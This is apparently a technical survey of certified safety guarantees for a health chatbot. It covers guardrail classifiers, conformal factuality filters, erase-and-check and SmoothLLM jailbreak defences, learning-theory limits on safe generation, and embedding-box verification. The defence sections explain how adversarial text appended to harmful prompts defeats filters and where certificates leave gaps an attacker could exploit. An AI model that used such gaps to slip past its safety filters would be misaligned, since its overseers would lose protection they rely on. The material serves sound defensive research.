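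The bound also can't fall below the score the classifier gives to harmless text. If that score is typically 0.001, a perfectly safe chatbot would get a certified risk of at least 0.001, or more than 300,000 times the yearly target.

*C-SafeGen* includes a text generation method that lowers this score. The model writes one claim at a time, with each claim ending roughly at a full stop or a new line, and the guardrail classifier checks the text so far. If the classifier doesn't rate the safe category above the unsafe ones by a set margin, the software deletes the latest claim and the model writes another. If the software deletes too many claims at the same place, it adds random disturbances to the model's stored internal state to help the model get past that point.

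The tests used two Llama-3.1 models and harmful requests from two standard collections, with added text meant to defeat the models' training. Claim-by-claim generation had the lowest average score of the six methods compared. It took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 with stored intermediate results, while generating ten answers and keeping the safest took more than 40. In a further test with a target average score of 0.10, every setting the method certified stayed below the target. A developer who tries many settings might find one that passes by luck, so the method divides δ among them. With ten settings and δ = 0.05, each must pass at δ = 0.005.

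Another theorem in *C-SafeGen* states that claim-by-claim generation gives the same distribution of finished answers as generating whole answers and discarding those that the guardrail rejects. This is false in general. Suppose an answer has two claims, and the model opens with A or B half the time each. Every continuation of A passes the guardrail, but only one in ten continuations of B does. If the software discards whole rejected answers, B opens 9% of those that remain. If it replaces only the second claim when the guardrail rejects it, B still opens 50%. All the remaining answers pass the guardrail under both methods, but the claim-by-claim method keeps many more that began in a dangerous direction, where the guardrail's misses may be more common.

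### Choosing a filter's threshold from labelled data

An operator can also choose an acceptable failure rate first and then adjust the system to meet it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this with almost no assumptions about the model. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to false statements. Their software splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, deletes the claims that score below a threshold and joins the rest into a shorter answer.

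To set the threshold, people check every claim in the answers to n calibration questions. For each question, there is a lowest threshold from which point on everything that remains is true. The operator sorts these n thresholds and, for an acceptable error rate α, uses the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 50 questions and α = 0.1, that is the 46th.

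The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the next user's question are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. The new question's threshold is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so it is no higher than the 46th calibration threshold with probability at least 46/51, or 90.2%. In that case every claim left in the answer is true. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the filter must then delete more true claims to meet it.

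Mohri and Hashimoto annotated GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, about a quarter of the original answers were free of false claims. The filter raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points by deleting roughly a tenth of the steps.

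The method needs too much data to meet the chatbot's target. The theorem requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1), so an error rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ would take about 310 million annotated answers, a year's traffic. With fewer, the proof supports only a threshold that deletes everything, since an empty answer counts as correct.

Filtering can also make an answer less safe even when every remaining claim is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) observes that Mohri and Hashimoto require only that each claim follow from the truth separately. Suppose the chatbot writes "Adults can take 400 mg" and "People with a stomach ulcer should not take this". If the second claim has the lower score, the filter may delete the warning and keep the dose. The guarantee still holds, but a reader with an ulcer could take the drug and end up in hospital.

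### How an average can hide a group

The probability in a conformal guarantee is an average over users. Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's users take blood thinners. A filter could meet a 95% guarantee even if half of the answers those users get still contained a false claim, as long as everyone else's answers contained none.

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

The guarantee is true, yet patients on blood thinners send 86,400 requests a day, and 43,200 of the answers they get contain an error. More calibration data from the same population wouldn't help, because it would only confirm the 95%. The same thing can happen with Clopper-Pearson intervals over a population and with *C-SafeGen*'s mean score.

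The operator can calibrate separately for this group if it knows that the group exists and can tell who belongs to it. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 labelled questions from the group, and a random sample would need about 190 questions to include that many. With exactly 19, the threshold has to be the highest that any of those questions needed, and applying that threshold may delete most of each answer. Someone with two uncommon conditions belongs to a still smaller group, and the operator soon has too few labelled questions to calibrate for such groups.

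The average is also taken over possible calibration samples. But an operator calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months, so the true rate of correct answers at that threshold is what matters. With 50 calibration questions and a 90% target, that rate has about an 11% chance of being below 85%, assuming independent questions and no tied scores. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A larger calibration set reduces this variation but does not solve the problem of the hidden group.

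### When the calibration data no longer match

Exchangeability fails when the users, the questions or the model change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the guarantee in that case in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*. They gave the models the relevant reference text for tasks involving biographies, mathematics and search-engine questions.

In one experiment, a threshold set using Mohri and Hashimoto's annotated GPT-4 claims was applied to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, especially when the target was high, with a large drop in mathematics. Some scoring methods still seemed to meet the target, but they deleted many more true claims and behaved differently with other models.

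In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and correctness dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought correctness back to the target, as the theory predicts, but many more answers were empty. The operator would also have to know in advance how many false claims to expect, because correctness stayed far below the target when the researchers added too few.

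They recommend reporting the share of answers that aren't empty and the correctness of those answers alone, because a filter that deletes everything would otherwise have a perfect record.

A smaller change can also break the match. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only the temperature and the numerical precision of the model's weights (quantization). Across eight small models and four datasets, tests that used the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstated how reliable the models would be under other settings. Operators often lower the precision to save money and may not think of this as changing the model.

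### Covering every small edit

A guarantee that averages over ordinary traffic doesn't protect against a malicious user who adds text to a harmful request so that the model no longer treats it as harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a check that covers every possible addition up to a fixed length.

The method, erase-and-check, needs a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The simplest version of the method handles text added to the end of a prompt. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the method rejects the prompt.

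Suppose the filter flags a request P on its own, and somebody appends up to d tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the filter flags it. This is true whatever the added tokens are and however the user found them, so it covers future attack methods too. For any collection of harmful prompts, the detection rate after such additions is at least the filter's detection rate on the originals, so a tester can certify the system without running any attacks.

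With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified rate was 92% on 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, caught all 120 of its test prompts, though by the Clopper-Pearson method this result is compatible with a true rate of 97%. Without the certified procedure, the same classifier caught none of the harmful prompts after an automated attack had added 12 tokens.

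Longer erasures and more general edits require more computation. The filter has to check about 1,800 versions to cover one block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere in a 100-token prompt. The number grows much faster if the added tokens can be scattered. On Kumar and colleagues' test prompts, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. At 10 requests a second, the chatbot would need about 280 graphics processors just to check for up to six. For a 100-token prompt, the filter would have to check 1.3 billion versions to cover up to six scattered tokens.

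Checking more versions also raises the chance of a false alarm, because a single flagged version is enough to reject the prompt. When the check covered only text added at the end, it passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Even at a 2% false alarm rate, it would reject about 17,000 harmless health questions a day.

The certificate covers only the detection of harmful requests, not the answers to other requests. Any sensible filter would pass the harmless question "How much ibuprofen can I take?", and the chatbot can still answer it with a dangerous dose. The certificate also doesn't cover a reworded harmful request unless the filter recognizes the new wording.

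### Random edits and a majority vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem by making N copies of the prompt, changing a random q% of the characters in each, and having the model answer them all. A judge labels the answers, and the software returns one that agrees with the majority. The idea is that attackers' added text tends to stop working when a few of its characters change, while an ordinary request usually still makes sense.

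Their theorem gives the probability that the defence succeeds. If a is the probability that a single edited copy draws a harmless answer,

success = Σ (t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) C(N,t) · aᵗ · (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

This is the probability that at least half the copies turn out harmless. The difficult part is finding a. Robey and colleagues assume that the added text is *k-unstable*, meaning the attack always fails if at least k of the text's characters change and always works otherwise. Then a depends only on how many of the random changes land in the added text, which is a counting problem.

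They call this a simplifying assumption, and their measurements support it only approximately. Changing 10% of the characters typically brought the attack's success rate below 1%, but not to zero. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the theorem with the same assumption.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters. The success rate declined gradually as more characters changed and didn't drop to zero at any particular point. For one type of attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

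success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

On this curve the rate never falls below 1.3%, however many characters change.

The relaxed assumption therefore replaces "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε". In the worked example, an organization accepts ε = 0.05, and the curve gives k = 6. The attacker added 100 of the prompt's 240 characters, and the software changes 24 of the 240 at random. At least six of the changes land in the added text with probability 0.978. Under the original assumption, a is therefore about 0.978, and a vote over ten copies fails about twice in 100 million attempts. Under the relaxed assumption, a is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929, and the vote can fail about twice in 100,000 attempts, so the bound is almost a thousand times weaker.

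Even the weaker figure isn't established by the fitted curve, because the relaxed theorem needs ε to hold for the particular text that the attacker added, and the curve is an average over many attacks. Suppose one attack in twenty survives every edit and the other nineteen never survive six changes. The average is still 5%, but the ten copies now fail together, so the defence fails against that one attack almost every time and about one time in twenty overall. This is the same problem as with the patients on blood thinners, except that an attacker can look for the bad cases and use them repeatedly.

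Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge their curves may not hold for other models and attacks. They also assume the attacker can't adapt to the random edits while the defence is running. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) fixes the operator's instructions and allows adversarial text only in the user's query. That restriction may suit a simple chatbot, but not one that also reads web pages or uploaded documents.

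Random edits also reduce accuracy for honest users. Changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of a prompt lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%. Such edits would be especially worrying for a health service, because one changed character can turn 10 mg into 90 mg.

### Does a certificate make the system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that "certified robustness" doesn't yet amount to security. They mostly have classifiers in mind, such as those that label images. A typical certificate for a classifier gives a distance around an input within which the predicted label can't change. It doesn't establish that the label is right, and the label may be wrong because an attacker has already altered the input. Their extreme example is a classifier that gives every input the same label with the same confidence,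 which would have a certificate for every input but be useless.

Their second objection concerns how the certificate measures distance. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values and the certificate covers changes of total size up to 1, where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker can exceed that limit by changing every value by slightly more than 0.01, perhaps without anyone noticing. Similarly, a text certificate that covers 20 added tokens doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the sentence.

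Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can show attackers where to search, and recommend sharing certificates only with people who have trusted access to the model. They agree that partial protection is better than none, but think the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect their other defences, and they call the likely result "security theater".

The first objection applies fully to a certificate that covers only the stability of a label. Erase-and-check does better because its certificate works in one direction. When it passes a prompt, the operator knows that the prompt isn't a harmful request the filter would recognize on its own, with up to d tokens added to it. This holds even when the user is unknown, and it rules out a class of attacks that defeated the same filter when it worked alone. Its value depends on how many harmful requests the filter recognizes without added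 tokens, which a tester can measure on labelled examples. SmoothLLM's theorem offers less because nobody can check its assumption for an attack that hasn't happened yet.

The danger of false confidence is harder to dismiss. An operator who reads "100% certified detection" may not notice that the figure comes from 120 prompts and covers only added text. For the health chatbot, the more serious misunderstanding would be to think that the guarantee covers the chatbot's advice. If a pregnant woman asks an ordinary question about painkillers, with nothing added to her prompt, a perfect filter would pass it to the model.

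## When no classifier can recognise the unsafe outputs

A limit on flagged answers is useful only if the judge catches a known share of the unsafe ones. That is realistic for wrong doses, because a pharmacist can check them against a reference book. But a plausible diet plan may do damage only after months, and some wrong answers look right to every doctor who reads them. An operator facing such a harm needs to know whether a better judge could detect it or whether no judge could.

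Learning theorists study an idealised version of this problem, in which the learner has unlimited time, computing power and examples. Their theorems show which kinds of examples a learner needs and which requirements no learner can meet.

### Identifying a language and generating from it

In this theory, a *language* is any set of texts, such as all correct answers to health questions. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an adversary and a learner. Both have the same list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, each with infinitely many texts. (A collection is *countable* if it fits in such a list.) The adversary secretly picks one candidate, K, and reveals its texts one at a time, in any order, as long as every text in K eventually appears. The learner can check whether a text belongs to any given candidate, but gets no feedback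 on whether its own guesses belong to K.

In the *identification* version, the learner guesses after each text which candidate is K, and wins if all its guesses are right from some point on. In the *generation* version, it instead outputs a text it hasn't seen, and wins if all its outputs belong to K from some point on. Winning "in the limit" means that this point may come arbitrarily late and that the learner may never detect that it has reached it.

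Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identification is impossible in general. The main idea of his proof can be explained with integers in place of texts. Suppose the candidates are "all integers from 0 up", "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on, plus "all integers". The adversary counts up from 0 until the learner guesses "from 0 up". It then reveals −1 and continues counting up until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, the adversary counts up forever and the learner never names the right set. If the learner always makes the expected guess, the adversary eventually reveals every integer, so the right set is "all integers" and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

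Generating from these candidates is easy, since the learner can always output a number larger than any it has seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm can generate in the limit from every countable collection. At step t, it takes the first t candidates and drops any that don't contain every text revealed so far. A remaining candidate is *critical* if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it on the list. Each critical candidate therefore lies inside the previous one, and the algorithm outputs a new text from the last.

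K eventually becomes critical and remains so, because any earlier candidate that lacks part of K drops out when the adversary reveals a text from that part. After that, the last critical candidate is either K or a subset of K, so every output is correct even though the algorithm can't identify which candidate is K.

The theorem puts no limit on the number of examples this takes. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues found in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* that the number is infeasible even for regular languages, the sets of texts that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. The algorithm may also end up generating texts from only a very narrow part of K. For example, a chatbot could win the generation game by answering every question with a new way of saying "ask your pharmacist".

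### Adding a set of harmful texts

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a safety condition to the game. The adversary picks a wanted language K and a harmful language H, each from its own list, and the two may overlap. It reveals the texts of both, labelled "wanted" or "harmful". The learner's outputs must come from K∖H, the wanted texts that are not harmful, and if that set is empty or finite, the learner must eventually abstain permanently. A text labelled "wanted" may still be harmful. For example, an answer that recommends 400 mg of ibuprofen might appear first as "wanted", in a leaflet, and later as "harmful", in a list of answers that hurt somebody.

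No learner can always identify the safe set. In the proof, K is the set of all integers. The non-negative even numbers are always harmful, and some or all of the negative numbers may be harmful too.

| Harmful numbers | Safe set that the learner must name |
|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, … | −1, −2, −3, … and 1, 3, 5, … |
| 0, 2, 4, … and −1 | −2, −3, −4, … and 1, 3, 5, … |
| 0, 2, 4, … and −1, −2 | −3, −4, −5, … and 1, 3, 5, … |
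| (and so on) | |
| 0, 2, 4, … and every negative number | 1, 3, 5, … |

The adversary labels all the integers "wanted", one by one, and also labels the even numbers from 0 up "harmful". When the learner names the safe set in the first row, the adversary labels −1 harmful. When the learner names the set in the second row, the adversary labels −2 harmful, and so on. If the learner ever fails to name the next set, the adversary stops labelling negative numbers harmful, and the learner stays wrong. Otherwise the adversary eventually labels every negative number harmful, so the correct safe set is 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the learner has given a wrong answer infinitely often.

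The learner fails even with labelled harmful examples because it never gets confirmation that a number is safe. The number −7 may carry only the label "wanted" for a million steps and then turn out to be harmful. Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the failure to texts that belong to neither the harmful set nor the safe one, but their construction has no such texts.

Safe generation is still possible in this construction, because the numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on are safe in every row of the table. A learner that outputs only those numbers never makes a mistake. The theorem therefore doesn't affect an operator who needs safe answers but doesn't need to know exactly which answers are safe.

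Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that safe generation is at least as hard as Gold's identification problem, because an algorithm that could always generate safely could also solve that problem. To compare two candidates A and B, they run the safe generator with A as the wanted set and B as the harmful one. If it abstains, they conclude that A lies inside B. They use these comparisons to sort the remaining candidates, placing each set before any larger set that contains it, and then guess the first one.

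The argument has a gap, because it assumes that by some finite time all the wrong candidates smaller than K have dropped out. In Gold's example, when K is the set of all integers, each set of the form "from −s up" eventually drops out, but others with larger s always remain, so the sorted list might never begin with K.

The main conclusion still holds, because the paper also has a direct proof that no algorithm can generate safely from every pair of collections. In a simpler example of the idea, every integer is wanted, and the harmful set is either the integers from −s up, for some s, or all integers. The adversary labels 0, 1, 2 and so on as harmful until the learner outputs a negative number. The learner must eventually do so, because the harmful set might be only the integers from 0 up. The adversary then labels −1 as harmful and waits for an output below −1, then does the same with −2,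 −3 and so on. In the end every integer is harmful, so the learner should have abstained from some point on, but it has produced outputs infinitely often.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee covers every countable collection, but adding one condition on the outputs removes it. In the simpler example, the whole difficulty comes from the requirement to abstain when no output is safe. If any output were acceptable then, the learner could succeed by always choosing an unseen number lower than every number labelled harmful so far. An operator should therefore check what a specification requires when no safe answer exists.

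### Where safe generation is possible

Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that safe generation is possible if every candidate for K contains infinitely many texts outside every candidate for H. The learner then never has to decide whether to abstain. It chooses a candidate for K that eventually lies inside the true K, and a candidate for H that eventually contains the true H. By assumption, infinitely many texts are in the first candidate but not the second, and all of them are safe once both choices are right.

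This condition has to hold for each kind of request, because a response that is safe for one request can be harmful for another. A health chatbot has endless ways to refer a user to a doctor, but suggesting a visit next week is harmful to someone who describes a heart attack.

Safe generation is also possible if K and H have only finitely many texts in common. Once the adversary has revealed all of these as harmful, any wanted text that the learner hasn't seen is safe. This seems encouraging for a chatbot whose answers stop at 200 tokens, because it can give only finitely many harmful answers. However, the guarantee may begin only after every one of those answers has appeared in the data with a label. (The impossibility proofs need infinitely many texts, so they don't strictly apply to this chatbot either.)

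Anastasopoulos and colleagues add that a learner can succeed if both lists allow identification and the learner can check whether one set is contained in another. No program can do this check for every pair of sets, even with complete descriptions of both, because it could then also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops, and no program can do that.

They conclude that "narrow definitions of safety are provably achievable in practice", while an overly broad definition of harm can make the task impossible. In their example of an easy case, the harmful set is all texts containing the word "bomb". A system can avoid that word without any learning, but the certificate would cover very little of what people mean by dangerous text.

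None of these results gives a failure rate. The impossibility proof shows that for any learner, an adversary can make it fail on some lists, but the same learner may succeed on every list that matters in practice. A learner that is wrong infinitely often may also be wrong only once in a billion answers. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) derives error rates in a version of this game. For a chosen rate β, it constructs a collection on which the lowest error rate any algorithm can achieve is β. These rates are specific to the constructed collections, so they can't be used to estimate how often a deployed chatbot will be wrong.

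### Correct outputs without a certificate

A learner that wins the generation game may never be able to show that it has won. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) study when it can in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*. In their version of the game, the generator offers an infinite set of possible outputs at each step, and it may issue a certificate only if that set lies inside every candidate language that fits the examples so far. They prove that a collection of languages allows certification exactly when each language in it contains some finite set of examples such that all the candidates containing those examples have infinitely many texts in common.

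A simple collection fails this test. Each candidate consists of all the positive whole numbers except one, and the missing number represents a single harmful output. A generator can succeed by always choosing the second-smallest number it hasn't seen. Once the adversary has revealed every number below the missing one, the smallest unseen number is the missing one, so the second-smallest is safe. But after any finite number of examples, any unseen number could still be the missing one, so the generator can never issue a certificate. A chatbot in this position might already be safe, but no number of good examples would justify claiming that it is.

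If the generator may ask an expert at each step whether a number of its choice belongs to K, it can ask about 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer is no, and then issue a certificate. But Mansouri and colleagues also prove that for some collections, no generator can certify its outputs even with such questions, although a learner can identify K from examples alone.

This certificate allows no chance of error. A sampling test at 99% confidence gives a weaker guarantee, so it may still provide a useful bound where the certificate is impossible.

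### Detecting hallucinations, with and without labelled errors

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) let K be the set of true statements and G the set of statements a model can produce. A detector sees the true statements one at a time and may ask whether any given statement is in G. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether G contains any false statements.

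Detection from true statements alone is possible exactly when identification is. If a learner can identify the set K of true statements, the detector can check the model's statements against it. For the converse, suppose a detector exists. The learner runs it on each candidate on the list, treating the candidate as the set of statements a model can produce. If a candidate lacks some true statement, the learner rejects it when that statement appears. If a candidate contains all the true statements and some false ones, the detector eventually flags it. Only finitely many candidates come before K on the list, so K is eventually the first to pass both tests.

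Identification is impossible for many collections, so detection is too. But the example Karbasi and colleagues use to illustrate the difficulty is an easy case. They state that no detector exists when the candidates for K are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. However, the smallest number in K identifies it, and the adversary has to reveal that number eventually.

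Detection becomes possible for every countable collection when the detector also gets labelled errors. Suppose the adversary goes through every possible statement, true or false, and labels each one correctly. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement in G labelled "false". If G contains such a statement, the detector eventually finds it, and if not, the detector never raises an alarm. These labels are more informative than those in the safe generation game, because a statement labelled "true" is certain to be true, whereas a text labelled "wanted" could still turn out to be harmful. Even so, only an alarm is conclusive, since a detector that has found nothing may not have reached the false statement yet.

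Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. They leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong.

The impossibility theorem is about the whole set of statements that a model can produce, and doesn't rule out fact-checking a single answer. In this game, a detector can call an answer false until it appears among the true statements, and will eventually be right, though that would be useless to a patient waiting for a reply.

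The definition of G also fits real models poorly. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every text some probability, however small, so G contains every false statement and the model always counts as hallucinating. The operator needs to know how often the model hallucinates, and neither theorem addresses that.

### What a proof system can't certify

Replacing the learned judge with formal proof doesn't remove every limit. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies this idea to records that contain a system's input, its output and the policy it must follow. The theorem covers any fixed proof system that proves only true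 statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For every sufficiently large n, such a system can't prove any statement of this form:

record x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n

If the system could prove, for some large n, that a particular record x has complexity of at least n, a program could search through all the proofs until it found such a statement and then print x. Apart from a fixed part, the program would need only about log n bits to specify n. The complexity of x would therefore be far less than n, and the system would have proved something false.

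This argument doesn't depend on the policy and would work equally well if the first half of the statement were "x equals x". The claim about complexity is the part that can't be proved, as Gregory Chaitin established in 1974. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, and for many policies it is false. If the policy is that an answer must have at most 200 words, a program can count the words in any answer, however random, and the count proves compliance. The system can't prove that the answer is random, but the operator doesn't need that proof.

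Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is sensible for many policies, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. If a fixed verifier really couldn't certify the complex outputs, there would be no valid proofs to attach to them.

For some policies, no fixed verifier can recognise every compliant output. Suppose a chatbot writes software, and its programs must never delete a file. Because of the halting problem, no sound verifier can prove compliance for every program that complies. This limit comes from what the policy requires and does not depend on Kolmogorov complexity. It also does not imply a failure rate, since a verifier might still handle nearly all the programs the chatbot writes.

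### Choosing harms that people can label

Labels work best when an expert can tell from the answer and the user's history whether the answer is harmful. A pharmacist can label both right and wrong doses, and the operator can write the maximum dose into a rule. Good answers alone, however many, are a weaker basis for a judge. A health service's existing leaflets therefore can't replace a set of labelled mistakes, including wrong answers that look right.

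Expert labels don't help if the filter applying them can't distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some specially constructed models give harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary models.

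When a diet plan does damage after months, nobody can reliably label it as unsafe on the day the chatbot writes it. The operator could replace the harm with something visible, such as any plan below a fixed number of calories a day, but the certificate wouldn't cover other dangerous diets. Or the operator could choose a framing that doesn't require anyone to recognise the harm, such as sampling only where several models agree, and then argue that enough of those models are safe.

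## Scores and regions in embedding space

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a slightly high dose from a fatal one, or show how close a harmless answer came to being flagged. A developer can get more detail from the text's embedding, either by fitting a numerical harm score to embeddings or by drawing a region around those of known harmful texts. The developer can then use geometry to prove a property of infinitely many points at once, which is impossible by testing points individually. But the proof applies to vectors, so it is useful only if the texts that matter have embeddings in the region.

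### From labels to scores

Suppose doctors rate 1,000 of the chatbot's answers from 0 (harmless) to 10 (possibly fatal). Linear regression finds the weights w and the offset b for which the predicted rating, w·v + b, comes closest to the doctors' ratings. Here v is an answer's embedding, and w·v means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The operator can then block any answer with a predicted rating above 3, say. If the doctors give only yes-or-no labels, logistic regression computes z = w·v + b in the same way and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

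σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Bounds on a linear score are easy to prove. If two embeddings are at most a distance r apart, their predicted ratings differ by at most r times the length of w. With a length of 4 and r = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.4. So if an answer has a predicted rating of 2, every vector within 0.1 of its embedding has a predicted rating of at most 2.4, and the filter blocks none of them. But this bound applies only to predicted ratings. If the doctors would have given that answer a 9, the same proof shows that the filter lets through the answer and every vector within 0.1 of its embedding.

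A region can also serve as the filter itself. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a filter for image generators. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to place a prompt such as "a man gets murdered" near the forbidden concept "murder", and to keep "a man gets kissed" away from it. The filter blocks a prompt if its embedding lies within a set distance of any concept on a list, and the operator can add concepts without retraining. Because the filter blocks everything within that distance by design, nobody needs to prove that it covers the region. Liu and colleagues used tests to check whether prompts about murder actually land there. A proof becomes useful when a classifier learns its own boundary and nobody knows whether it flags all of a given region.

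### What a small region contains

Researchers first developed such proofs for images. Changing every pixel of a photograph by a tiny amount produces another image that looks almost the same, so a small box around the photograph in pixel space contains only similar images.

In text, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens occupies 100,000 isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A small ball around the vector for "ibuprofen" may contain no other token, and the nearest one may be "paracetamol", a drug that appears in similar sentences but has a different maximum dose. Whole sentences present the same difficulty. Most vectors near a sentence's embedding don't correspond to any sentence, and those that do may correspond to sentences on the same topic with a different meaning.

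In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this the *embedding gap* and measure its effects. One of their classifiers takes a question as a vector of 30 numbers and decides whether it is medical, so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. They drew boxes round 989 medical questions and used a program called ERAN to try to prove that the classifier labels every point in a box "medical". They then made 11,209 new versions of the questions by adding typing errors, deleting or moving words and rewriting sentences, and counted how many landed in any of the boxes.

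| Regions | Boxes with a proof | New versions inside a box |
|---|---|---|
| One large box round all the medical questions, trimmed to exclude the others | 0% | 37.13% |
| A cube round each question, 0.1 wide | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| A cube round each question, 0.01 wide | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| A box round each question and several rewritten versions of it | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The proofs succeeded for 97.86% of the smallest cubes, but those cubes contained only 10 of the 11,209 new versions. In 30 dimensions, a cube one tenth as wide has 10⁻³⁰ of the volume, so it is easy to verify but contains almost none of the new versions. The success rate alone would suggest that the classifier was very well protected, so Casadio and colleagues recommend that researchers always report both figures.

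Boxes fitted to rewritten versions covered about as many new versions as the wider cubes, and ten times as many of the boxes had a proof. A more precise verifier, Marabou, raised the share with a proof from 50.09% to 61.57%. Adding the rewritten questions to the training data lowered this to 38.22%. Searching each box during training for the point that the classifier handled worst, and training on that point, raised the share to 82.24%, and to 88.41% with another verifier.

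The coverage figures include boxes without a proof, so those with a proof may cover fewer new versions. The new versions are all edits of the questions that the boxes surround, so a question from a patient with a different complaint is probably less likely to fall in a box.

A verified box can also contain sentences of the wrong kind. In later experiments, Casadio and colleagues used the language model Vicuna to rewrite questions, and it changed "How long will I be contagious?" to "How many years will I be contagious?" That is still a medical question, but a different one. Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's medical rewrites. One was sure that the label "medical" still applied to 88% of them, and the other was sure for 74%.

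How much this matters depends on what the proof establishes. If it shows that the filter blocks everything in the box, a harmless sentence there causes a false alarm. A proof that the filter allows everything in the box is riskier, because a dangerous sentence there gets through and is certified as safe.

### The worst corner of a box

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026) applies this approach to guardrail classifiers. Large language models are hard to verify end to end, so the method examines only the classifier's last step, which takes the vector v computed from the prompt and flags the prompt if σ(w·v + b) exceeds a threshold τ.

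The researchers collect the vectors of known harmful prompts and record the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value uᵢ in each dimension i. These limits define the box. Since σ(z) rises whenever z rises, the lowest score in the box is at the point with the lowest z. Each term of the sum can take its lowest value independently of the others, so

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The minimum value of z in the box, z_min, occurs at the corner where each coordinate is at its lower limit if its weight is positive and at its upper limit if its weight is negative. If σ(z_min) is above τ, the classifier flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact and takes a single pass through the weights.

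A two-dimensional example shows how it works. Let w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and τ = 0.5, so the classifier flags a prompt when z is positive. It flags all three known harmful prompts:

| Vector | z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| (2, 2) | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The box runs from 1 to 2 in the first dimension and from 0.5 to 2 in the second. Its worst corner is (1, 2), where z = 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the score is 0.38. The box fails, although none of the three prompts is at that corner.

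The three points lie roughly on a diagonal, so a box turned by 45 degrees fits them more tightly. In this box, the sum of the two coordinates runs from 1.5 to 4, and the first coordinate minus the second runs from 0 to 0.5. Since z equals half the sum plus 1.5 times the difference minus 0.5, its lowest value is 0.75 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.25. The score there is 0.56, so the box passes. The classifier and the prompts haven't changed, so the result depends partly on the choice of box. *Beyond Red-Teaming* rotates its boxes to fit the data, and also tries several smaller boxes around clusters of prompts.

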